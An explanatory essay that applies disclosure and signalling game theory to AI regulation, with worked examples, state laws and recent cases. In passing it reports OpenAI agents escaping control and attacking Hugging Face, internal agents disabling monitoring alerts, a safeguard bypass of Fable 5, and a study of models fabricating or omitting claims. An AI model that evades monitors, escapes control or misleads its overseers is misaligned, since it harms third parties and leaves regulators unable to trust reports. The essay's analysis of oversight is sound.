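# Hard and soft evidence between a regulator and an AI developer: what verifiable commitments make possible

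## What makes evidence hard, and why a regulator needs it

A regulator of artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide whether a company may train a larger model, release one to the public, or keep one running after an incident. The company knows far more than the regulator about what the model can do, which tests it failed, and how well its safeguards work. The regulator can check some of what the company tells it and has to take the rest on trust.

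Economists have studied this kind of situation since the early 1980s using game theory and mechanism design. Game theory analyses decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, and mechanism design looks for rules that would produce a desired result. In both fields, economists distinguish a *soft statement* (or "cheap talk"), which any developer could make whether or not it is true, from *hard evidence*, a message that a developer can send only if certain facts hold, so that sending it proves them.

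### What the two parties know, want and fear

The developer almost always wants permission. The regulator wants to give it to safe developers and refuse it to unsafe ones, but usually cannot tell them apart without help, because much of the technical expertise is inside the companies. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), SB 53, starts from that fact. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law has companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

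Federal review in the United States is voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to create a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would make review by the National Security Agency mandatory. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model.

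The US government has already found another way to put a model on hold. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government placed both models under export controls. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, the bypass exposed no unusual capability, and a newly trained classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls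 on 30 June.

Nearly all of that is the developer's own account, including the claim that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are extraordinarily strong. To a member of the public, it is a soft statement, but the officials making the decision had better evidence because they had CAISI's test results.

A developer may misstate the facts or leave some out. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, visited OpenAI three times to investigate how the company's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. That account contains no evidence that the omissions were deliberate, and the investigators praised the access they eventually got, but a less experienced team might have missed the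 gaps.

Developers have their own grounds for caution. Reuters also found that AI companies worry about evaluators who work inside their offices and might take proprietary information to rivals. What a company guards most closely can overlap with what an outsider needs in order to judge a model's risk, so the two sides end up arguing over redactions. (These are private evaluators and not officials, but officials change jobs too.)

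A regulator that keeps a developer's secrets can still hurt the developer by using what it learns to set stricter requirements. *Market power and regulation* (2014), the Nobel Prize organisation's introduction to the work of the economist Jean Tirole, describes how this happens when an authority can sign only short contracts with a firm, one after another. If a firm with low costs works hard and makes a large profit under the first contract, the authority tightens the next one. A firm that expects this hides its low costs by working less hard from the start. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) credits Tirole and his co-authors with showing how severely it limits what firms reveal. Similarly, an AI developer that shows it can block 99% of some class of attack at little cost has reason to expect 99% as next year's minimum.

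### What a message proves

*Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) sets out the standard way to model this. A developer's *type*, *t*, is everything it privately knows that matters to the decision, including what it can prove. Two equally safe developers are different types if one kept its test logs and the other threw them away. Each type can send any message in a set *M(t)*, and the *evidence structure* lists these sets for all types. Sending a message *m* proves only that the sender is one of the types that can send *m*.

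Their example is a person who may or may not be able to play the piano. Type *p* can play and type *n* cannot. The two possible messages are performing a classical sonata and banging on the keys at random, so *M(p)* = {sonata, banging} and *M(n)* = {banging}. The sonata proves that the person can play, since only *p* can perform it. Banging proves nothing, because both types can do it.

A pianist can prove that she can play, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that she can't. It is often possible to prove a fact but not its absence. This is a problem for AI regulation because what a regulator most wants proved is often an absence, such as the absence of a dangerous capability or of a way around the safeguards. The Amazon researchers could prove that a bypass existed by showing one, but nobody can show that none exists in the same way. Anthropic reported on 30 June that no one had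 yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a prompt that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. In the same post, it said that making any model fully robust was probably impossible. Failed attempts by skilled people should raise one's confidence, but a model with an undiscovered jailbreak could have produced the same record of failures.

For the definitions to be coherent, evidence must meet two conditions, which Dekel (2016) states in *On Evidence in Games and Mechanism Design*. It must be true, so no type can present evidence that rules itself out. It must also be consistent, so any type that the evidence doesn't rule out must be able to present it too. The second condition means we have to account for anyone who could forge the evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues observe that someone who shows a deed to a house with her name on it proves that she has either owned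 a house or acquired a forged document. Similarly, a safety certificate proves that its holder is one of the developers able to get one, and whether all of those developers are safe depends on the certifier.

How hard a piece of evidence is therefore depends on its circumstances as well as on the document itself. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the example of insurance, which people can buy against rain, because a contract can refer to it and a court can establish whether it fell, but not against feeling discouraged. Hanson suggests that people treat information as verifiable when they can ask many different sources and reliably get the same confident answer, though he admits he has no clear theory of when that happens. By this standard, Anthropic's claim that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities is fairly verifiable,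 since anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could run the comparison again. A company's description of an internal test on an unreleased model is much less verifiable.

### When one message cannot prove everything

Sometimes a developer has more evidence than it can present. Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with a second piano example, which has two styles of music and four types of performer: *n* can't play, *c* can play classical music, *b* can play blues, and *a* can play anything. The audience has time for only one piece.

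A classical piece proves that the performer is either the classical specialist (*c*) or the all-rounder (*a*), and a blues piece proves that she is either the blues specialist (*b*) or the all-rounder. A type has *maximal evidence* if a single message proves as much as all of that type's evidence together. The classical specialist has maximal evidence because the classical piece proves as much as she ever could. The non-player has it trivially, because she can't prove anything. The all-rounder doesn't have it, because her two pieces together would prove that she is *a*, while either piece alone leaves open that she is a specialist.

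A message is maximal evidence for type *t* if every type able to send it can also send everything *t* can. An evidence structure is *normal* if every type has such a message. The first piano example is normal, and the second fails to be only because the audience stays for just one piece. If the audience stays for two, a message becomes a pair of performances, the all-rounder plays one of each, and the structure is normal.

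Dekel gives limited attention as a reason normality can fail, and regulators have limited attention too. A developer might have strong safeguards against both cyberattacks and biological weapons, while the review team has 30 days and only enough staff to test one of the two. Whichever the team tests, the developer looks no better than a rival that is strong only in that area.

### Evidence, promises and hard devices

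Evidence concerns the past or present, such as a test that a company ran last month or a safeguard in place today, while a promise concerns future conduct. People confuse the two, partly because companies publish them in the same documents. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 reports test results, then commits the company to giving the government early access to future models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to notifying officials of significant jailbreaks. No message that the company sent in June 2026 could prove that it would do these things in 2027, because a company that didn't intend to keep the commitments could have published the same words. A signed copy would be hard evidence only that the company made the promise.

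Evidence also goes out of date. Proof that a model was safe in March does not show that the version retrained in May is safe. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would require another review before a developer deploys a substantially modified model.

Making a promise binding or checkable requires a *hard device*, which is an instrument or arrangement whose reports its owner cannot falsify, or whose commitments its owner cannot revoke. A tamper-proof meter provides such reports, as would a chip that signs statements about the software it is running. A developer can bind itself by placing money with a third party, with instructions to pay it out if the developer breaks its promise. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies a more unusual device that lets each party bind itself to reveal private information only on certain conditions.

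A mechanism can bind someone to a promise without being able to establish the facts the promise depends on. Hanson's example is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. Smart contracts can act on anything directly visible on the blockchain, but their designers struggle to supply them with outside facts, including most facts that an ordinary court would accept. An irrevocable promise to halt training "if the model becomes dangerous" has the same weakness, because it binds nobody until someone can establish that the model has become dangerous.

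Regulators need commitment devices too. A regulator's assurance that it won't leak what it sees or tighten the rules afterwards is a promise about the future, so it is soft for the same reason as the developer's promise.

### Approve or hold: a worked example

A small example shows how to measure the value of evidence. A developer is safe with probability 0.6. The developer knows whether it is safe, but the regulator knows only this probability. The regulator can approve the developer's model or hold it.

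| | Approve | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe (probability 0.6) | Regulator +1, developer +1 | Both 0 |
| Developer is unsafe (probability 0.4) | Regulator −2, developer +1 | Both 0 |

If the regulator believes with probability *q* that the developer is safe, approval gives it an expected payoff of *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−2), or 3*q* − 2. This is zero at *q* = 2/3, so the regulator approves only if *q* is at least 2/3. The threshold rises with the loss from a wrong approval. If that loss were 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 0.9.

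If the regulator knows only that the developer has a 0.6 probability of being safe, its expected payoff from approval would be 3 × 0.6 − 2 = −0.2. It therefore withholds approval, and both parties get 0. A safe developer is denied an approval that the regulator would have given if it had known the developer was safe.

A safe developer cannot prove that it is safe by saying so, since an unsafe developer would say the same. Older economic models of communication solve this problem by using differences in what people want. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, for example, some actions are easier for able workers than for others, so taking those actions reveals ability. But safe and unsafe developers both want approval and value it equally. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that when what the informed party wants does not depend on the facts, it cannot credibly communicate them without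 evidence.

Now suppose a safe developer can prove it is safe. As in the first piano example, the safe type can present the proof or stay silent, and the unsafe type can only stay silent. The safe developer presents its proof and the regulator approves. If the developer stays silent, the regulator infers that it is unsafe and holds. This is the simplest case of what economists call unraveling. The regulator expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Before it knows its own type, the developer also expects 0.6.

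The change leaves no one worse off. The unsafe developer still gets nothing, and all of the developer's gain goes to the safe type. This result depends on the regulator's initial belief that the developer is safe being below its bar for approval. If the developer were safe with probability 0.7, the regulator would approve without any evidence, expecting 3 × 0.7 − 2 = 0.1, and the developer would get 1 for certain. Requiring proof would raise the regulator's expected payoff to 0.7 and cut the developer's to 0.7, with the unsafe type bearing all of the loss. On these numbers, a developer whose regulator already trusts it enough to approve has no reason to want better evidence to exist.

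## Working out what statements alone can achieve

Before a regulator asks for evidence, it should work out how much it could learn from statements alone. Evidence costs money and can expose secrets, so it is worth demanding only for what it adds to that baseline.

In the approval example, the baseline is zero, because safe and unsafe developers both want approval and would say whatever would win it. A longer questionnaire doesn't help, since an unsafe developer can give the same answers as a safe one.

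### When the two sides want nearly the same thing

A developer's statements can be informative when different types of developer want different decisions from the regulator. A developer might want a somewhat wider release than its safeguards justify, but not an unlimited one, because a disaster would hurt the company too. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a party in that position can credibly say. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a message in this model as an implicit request for a decision, which is informative because different types would make different requests.

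Suppose the regulator chooses how widely a company may release a model, from 0 (to nobody) to 1 (to everybody). The safeguards justify some level *t*. The developer knows *t*, while the regulator thinks every level from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the regulator allows a release of *a*, the payoffs are:

- Regulator: −(*a* − *t*)²
- Developer: −(*a* − *t* − *b*)²

The regulator wants *a* to equal *t*, and the developer wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is the developer's *bias*. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic version of the model, after its uniform probabilities and squared losses.

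Exact reporting can't be an equilibrium here. If the regulator believed exact reports, a developer with *t* = 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. If the regulator learned to subtract 0.1, the developer would report 0.7, and so on. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the developer divides the scale into intervals and in effect reports only which interval *t* lies in.

With two intervals, the developer says "low" if *t* is below some cut *x* and "high" if it is above. On hearing "low", the regulator picks the middle of the lower interval, *x*/2. On hearing "high", it picks the middle of the upper one, (1 + *x*)/2. A developer exactly at the cut must be indifferent between these decisions, or developers just beside it would switch messages. Its favourite decision, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

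*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*.

For a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the regulator allows 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it admits that its safeguards are weak. A developer at 0.35 would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "high".

The same reasoning applies at every cut, so each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Three intervals of lengths *L*, *L* + 4*b* and *L* + 8*b* fit into a scale of length 1 only if *b* is below 1/12, or about 0.083, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two. At a bias of 0.25, the lower of the two intervals has zero length, and at that bias or above the regulator learns nothing from the developer's statements.

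| Developer's bias | Most intervals possible | Cuts | Regulator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

These are the best cases. There is also always an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores what the developer says, because a developer that is ignored has no reason to make its statements informative.

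The intervals get longer towards the top, so bad news is more precise than good news. With a bias of 0.1, "low" narrows *t* to an interval of length 0.3 and "high" to one of length 0.7. A developer may publish a safety score of 0.87, but if developers with *t* = 0.4 would publish it too, the regulator can only read it as "high".

The developer also loses from this vagueness. Its average loss is the regulator's plus *b*², or 0.041 at a bias of 0.1. If it could prove *t*, its loss would be 0.010, so before learning its type, this developer would prefer to have its reports checked.

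### The limit on any arrangement built on statements

A regulator might hope to do better with a cleverer procedure, such as several rounds of questions or separate interviews with the engineers. There is a way to find the limit of all such procedures at once. An outcome assigns a decision *a*(*t*) to each type *t*. It is *incentive compatible* if no type gains by passing itself off as another:

*u*(*a*(*t*), *t*) ≥ *u*(*a*(*t*′), *t*) for every pair of types *t* and *t*′,

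where *u*(*a*, *t*) is what type *t* gets from decision *a*.

Any type of developer can make any soft statement. So under any procedure, an unsafe developer can give the answers a safe one would give at every step and receive the safe developer's decision. It will do this if it prefers that decision. Every outcome that statements alone can achieve must therefore satisfy the inequality.

In the approval example, *u* is the probability of approval. The inequality requires each type's probability to be at least as high as the other's, so the two must be equal. If the regulator approves both types with probability *p*, its expected payoff is −0.2*p*, so its best choice is *p* = 0. No procedure that uses only statements can improve on that, even if the regulator commits in advance to a response. With proof, it could expect 0.6. Hard evidence loosens the condition because a type can't imitate another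 whose evidence it lacks.

When interests partly coincide, a binding promise by the regulator helps. For example, the regulator can let the developer choose any release level up to a cap of 1 − *b*, where *b* is the developer's bias. With a bias of 0.1, the developer chooses a level 0.1 higher than its safeguards justify until it reaches the cap of 0.9. The regulator's average squared error is about 0.009, compared with 0.031 from talk alone. Even at a bias of 0.25, where talk conveys no information, a cap of 0.75 halves the regulator's error. The promise has to be binding because the developer's choice reveals what it knows. With a bias of 0.1, a developer that chooses 0.6 reveals that the right level is 0.5, and a regulator free to change its mind would then impose 0.5. A developer that expected this would stop choosing the level it wants.

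### Fines, reluctance to lie and reputation

So far lying has carried no penalty. Suppose the regulator approves any developer that declares itself safe, then fines it *F* if the declaration is found to be false. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, which keeps that benefit even if it is caught. If the probability of detection is *d*, an unsafe developer expects 1 − *dF* from lying and 0 from admitting the truth. The fine deters the lie only if *dF* is at least 1. The fine must therefore be at least ten times the value of approval if one lie in ten is detected, and at least a hundred times if one in a hundred is.

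If nothing could ever contradict the statement, *d* is zero and no fine is large enough to deter a lie. A penalty for lying therefore relies on evidence that arrives after the statement, and it can't replace evidence altogether.

Investigators also have to distinguish liars from honest developers. If the authorities wrongly fine a safe developer with probability *e*, that developer will declare itself safe only if *eF* is no more than 1. The fine must therefore be between 1/*d* and 1/*e*. With *d* at 0.1 and *e* at 0.05, that means between 10 and 20. If investigators do no better than chance, *d* equals *e*, and any fine that deters liars also cancels an honest developer's expected gain from approval.

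Some people dislike lying even when nobody will find out, and a company whose staff feel that way may find it costly to get a false statement written. In the approval example, this cost adds to *dF*. The economist Navin Kartik has studied its effect in Crawford and Sobel's setting. His *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) finds that as the cost of misreporting shrinks, the model approaches pure cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) finds that people inflate their claims when lying is costly, and that at the top of the scale different types still make the same claim, however high the cost.

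To see why, suppose a developer that claims *m* when the truth is *t* incurs a loss of *k*(*m* − *t*)². If the scale had no ends, there would be an equilibrium in which every developer overstated by *b*/*k*. With a bias *b* of 0.1 and *k* of 0.5, every developer adds 0.2, and the regulator subtracts 0.2 and learns the truth exactly. A developer that didn't exaggerate would look worse than it is. But real scales have a maximum. If it is 1, a developer at 0.95 can't claim 1.15, so the best developers and the merely good ones make the same maximum claim.

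Reputation deters lying much as a fine does, because a developer caught lying loses future business. Suppose a regulator's trust is worth 0.2 a year to a developer that values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. If the developer loses that trust permanently, starting next year, it loses 0.2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 1.8, in present value. A lie worth 1 is then unattractive only if the chance of detection is at least 1/1.8, or about 56%. Repeated dealing helps a regulator that will learn the truth fairly soon, but it helps much less when a company expects the next two years to decide its future.

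Penalties also change what developers leave out. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), AI language models played a game in which a sender mixed checkable and uncheckable claims and a receiver could check only some of them. The rules penalized the sender only when a perfectly reliable check contradicted an explicit claim. Across simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings, senders shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as the researchers changed what the receiver could verify. The models were pursuing goals the researchers gave them, so the results are weak evidence of how often companies mislead officials. But any developer under a law against false statements faces the same choice, since leaving a subject out is usually safer than lying about it.

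### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have both passed laws that back developers' statements with fines. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

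Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, has the same ban and exemption.

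| Statement | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Who could detect a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public; fine for breaking it or lying about compliance | Same | Staff, and any evaluators the company invites in |
| Transparency report | Public; fine for false claims about catastrophic risk | Same | Staff and evaluators; outsiders can repeat some tests on the released model |
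| Summary of risks from internal use | Confidential; same fine | Confidential; same fine | Mainly staff |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Confidential; due in 15 days; fine for not reporting | Confidential; due in 72 hours; fine for not reporting | Staff and victims |
| Share of research led by AI | No specific duty | No specific duty | Staff |

In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators cut the state's maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. Cooley reports that New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million.

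Even if detection were certain, a single fine of $1 million would deter only lies worth less than that. At a one-in-ten chance of detection, it would deter only lies worth less than $100,000. The smallest developer that counts as large has revenue of about $1.4 million a day. Revenue isn't profit, and a state could count several violations, but the fine is unlikely to sway a developer deciding whether to admit something that would delay a release by a month. The ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause in each law mentions only large ones.

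The good-faith exemption protects developers from fines for honest mistakes, which lowers *e*. But it also lowers *d*, because the state has to address what the company knew and whether its belief was reasonable, as well as what was true. A company that monitors its models poorly can more easily say in good faith that it has seen nothing wrong. The requirement that the statement be reasonable limits this, but somebody still has to show what a reasonable company would have looked for.

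Confidentiality also lowers the chance of detection. Both states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from their public records laws, for good reasons that include trade secrets and security. But the outside researchers who might notice that a report was wrong will never read it. SB 53 partly offsets this by protecting employees who report violations and by requiring developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years. New York dropped its whistleblower section, but the office that enforces the RAISE Act can write rules requiring further reports.

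A developer that writes its own framework decides how easy that framework is to break. "We will assess cyber risks before release" is almost impossible to violate, while a promise to run a named test and withhold any model that scores above a stated threshold is easy to check. Fining companies for breaking their frameworks therefore gives them a reason to write vague ones. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" nearly the same list. New York's wording leaves less room for vagueness, but how much less will depend on enforcement.

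### How a false assurance comes to light

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

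No court has tested the allegations. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that every major AI laboratory faces it. Still, by both sides' accounts, the evidence against the assurance came from a victim outside the company. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might never have had a reason to doubt the assurance.

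OpenAI may well have believed its assurance. The Associated Press also reports that the company disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer in that position could sincerely report that its monitors had found nothing. Fines and reputation only give a company reasons to say what it believes, and in this case the belief could have been wrong.

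The state has found it hard to get answers by asking. It subpoenaed OpenAI in September, but the attorney general says the company still hasn't answered detailed questions about similar incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, describes the replies as public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records, but the state can't easily tell whether it has received all of them.

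The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. The attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges. The penalty would then grow with the gain, unlike one capped at $1 million. Repayment alone still wouldn't deter a lie, because a company that gains 1 by lying and repays it only if caught, with probability *d*, expects to keep 1 − *d*.

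SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only where this materially increases catastrophic risk, and it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. In August, OpenAI asked for a stronger law that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring would produce records that could later contradict a company's statements.

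### Figures that laboratories measure themselves

Some statements that matter to policy fall largely outside these laws. Suppose a company announces that its AI systems now lead a quarter of its research. Officials would want to know this, because AI that does AI research could speed up everything else they are trying to regulate. But the company decides what counts as research and as leading it, and it chooses who does the rating. Outsiders lack the project records needed to repeat the measurement. The figure would fall under SB 53's ban only if it amounted to a statement about catastrophic risk or the company's management of it, and even then a generous definition adopted in good faith might be lawful.

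Publishing the figure can make it more informative than a private briefing. The company would like investors to overestimate its progress and regulators to underestimate it, but it can't do both with one public number. In the uniform-quadratic model, with *t* as the true share, suppose the company wants investors' estimate to be 0.3 too high and the regulator's to be 0.2 too low, and cares equally about each. For a public statement, these biases average to 0.05 upwards, so the company can credibly distinguish three intervals. In private, it could tell investors nothing credible and could distinguish at most two intervals for the regulator. Even in public, both audiences could infer from an announced figure of 25% only that the true share was between 13% and 47%.

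## Predicting what the developer will disclose by choice

A regulator may not have to demand hard evidence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that, under certain conditions, a developer that wants a favourable decision will volunteer everything it can prove. When a condition fails, some developers stay silent, and what the regulator can infer from their silence depends on which condition failed.

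### Unraveling, from the best type down

Suppose again that the regulator chooses how widely a developer may release a model, from 0 to 1, and wants the release to match the level *t* that the safeguards justify. This time the developer wants the widest possible release, so its statements alone would carry no information. Let *t* be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, all equally likely. Every developer can either prove its *t* at no cost or stay silent.

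If nobody proved anything, the regulator would allow every developer the average, 0.5. A developer at 0.8 would do better by proving its level. The average of the rest would then be 0.4, so a developer at 0.6 would prove its level too. That would lower the average to 0.3, so a developer at 0.4 would do the same. Only the worst type would stay silent, so the regulator could infer its level from its silence.

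This story begins with everyone silent. The general proof, which Ben-Porath and colleagues set out, shows that no other pattern of disclosure can survive either:

1. The best type gets exactly 0.8. It can't get less, because it could prove its level, and it can't get more, because the regulator never believes that anyone is better than 0.8.
2. No lower type can send the message that the best type sends. A lower type that could send it would do so, and the regulator's estimate on seeing it would fall below 0.8.
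3. The regulator therefore never mistakes the second-best type for the best one, so that type gets at most 0.6. It can prove its level, so it also gets at least 0.6.
4. The same argument applies to each type below.

The regulator sustains this outcome by holding *sceptical beliefs*, meaning that it assumes every message comes from the worst type able to send it. It reads "at least 0.6" as 0.6 and silence as 0.2. The developer therefore gains nothing by being vague, and the regulator's suspicions turn out to be correct.

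Unraveling doesn't require a developer to prove exactly how good its safeguards are. The developer only needs a message that no developer with worse safeguards could send, such as proof that its safeguards are at least as good as they actually are. It may be unable to prove even that much when the regulator wants proof that something doesn't exist, such as a jailbreak, so unraveling is less likely to reveal facts of that kind.

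### When the developer may have nothing to show

A company that says nothing about its model's hacking ability may have tested it and disliked the results, or it may never have run the test. Ronald Dye modelled this uncertainty in 1985, and Jung and Kwon corrected his analysis in 1988. In their model, a developer has proof of *t* with probability *q*. A developer with no proof can't show that it has none, so a developer with bad results can pretend it has no results.

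Let *t* be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let *v* be the release that the regulator allows a silent developer. A developer with proof shows it if *t* is above *v* and hides it if *t* is below. The silent developers are then a mixture:

- a share 1 − *q* of all developers, who have no proof and whose average level is ½
- a share *qv*, who are hiding proof and whose average level is *v*/2

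The regulator allows the silent their average level, so

*v* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *qv* × *v*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qv*].

This simplifies to *qv*² + 2(1 − *q*)*v* − (1 − *q*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*v* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

If developers have evidence 75% of the time, the square root of the probability that they have none is 0.5, and those below 1/3 stay silent. If they have evidence 96% of the time, the square root is 0.2 and the cutoff falls to 1/6.

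| Chance that a developer has evidence | Cutoff for hiding it | Share of developers who are silent | Share of the silent who are hiding evidence | Regulator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 0.057 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 0.037 |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% | 0.009 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 0.003 |

Without any evidence, the regulator's error would be 0.083, so even patchy evidence helps. But the cutoff only halves when the chance of having evidence rises from 75% to 96%. Concealment by some developers also hurts those who have no evidence to show. At 96%, a company whose safeguards justify 0.9 is allowed only 1/6 if it kept no records.

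A regulator probably faces this problem if silent companies can give a believable reason for having no results. California's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of its agents' escape shows how hard such a reason can be to judge. An outside official could not tell a silent company that had missed the signs, and so had nothing to report, from one that had ignored them. Anything that makes it more certain that evidence exists, such as a legal duty to run a named test, raises *q* and makes silence more damning.

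A regulator can also infer more from a longer silence. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a 2003 model by Shin in which a company's manager receives proof of successes and failures at random dates, publishes each success at once and never publishes a failure. Suppose a developer follows the same policy for a safeguard that has an even chance of working, and each month has an even chance of obtaining proof of whether it works. The probability that the safeguard works falls to 1/3 after one silent month, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three. If the law forced the developer to publish whatever it found, silence would mean only that no proof had arrived, and the probability would stay at 1/2.

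Sometimes the regulator knows that a developer has evidence but not how much. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies a hedge fund that shows investors its recent trading record and can choose where the record starts. However long the record is, the fund may have left out earlier bad weeks. A developer that reports its safety tests "since March" can likewise leave out bad results from before March.

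Jiang also finds that a developer that reports a failure may still be hiding others. Suppose a developer's six test runs, in order, were fail, fail, pass, fail, pass, pass. Passes outnumber failures by two in both the last two runs and the last four. In the equilibria Jiang studies, where senders tell the whole truth if it makes them no worse off, the developer reports at least the last four. Developers with only two runs can't produce a record of four, so the regulator would think less of a two-run report. The developer's report therefore includes a failure, but it may leave out the first two.

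### When proof is expensive

A developer may also keep quiet because showing its evidence would take months of staff time or reveal how its systems work. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 studied costly disclosure. Suppose every developer has proof and showing it costs *c*. Let *x* be the level at which a developer is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. It gets *x* − *c* if it proves its level and *x*/2, the average of everyone below *x*, if it stays silent. These are equal when *x* = 2*c*. At a cost of 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent, and at a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

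In Dye's model, some developers who stay silent are excellent but lack proof. Here, if disclosure costs every developer the same amount, all the silent ones are weak, so the regulator can treat silence harshly without hurting a good developer. If costs differ, a strong developer with valuable secrets may also stay silent. The regulator can test for this by lowering the cost of disclosure, for example by reading the documents at the developer's offices and taking no copies. This should make a developer more willing to show them if cost was the reason for its silence, but it won't if the developer has no records or bad ones.

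Lowering the cost of disclosure also benefits developers. The regulator's decisions average 0.5 whether or not anyone discloses, so strong developers gain exactly what weak ones lose, before counting the cost of disclosing. When that cost is 0.1, 80% of developers disclose, and the average developer's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.42. Only the regulator benefits overall, as its average squared error drops from 0.083 to less than 0.001.

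### When the decision is yes or no

Unraveling requires a regulator that rewards the developer for every increase in its confidence that the developer is safe, and a regulator that only approves or refuses doesn't do this. In the earlier approval example, the regulator needed at least a 2/3 chance that the developer is safe. If it already puts that chance at 0.7, it can approve everyone, so even the best developer gains nothing by proving more.

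A doubtful regulator can end up in a similar position. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) study a sender that can make any true statement about its type, however vague, to a receiver with a fixed list of possible decisions. They show that an outcome that gives each type a definite decision is an equilibrium if each type does at least as well as it would by revealing everything, and each decision is the receiver's best choice given which types receive it.

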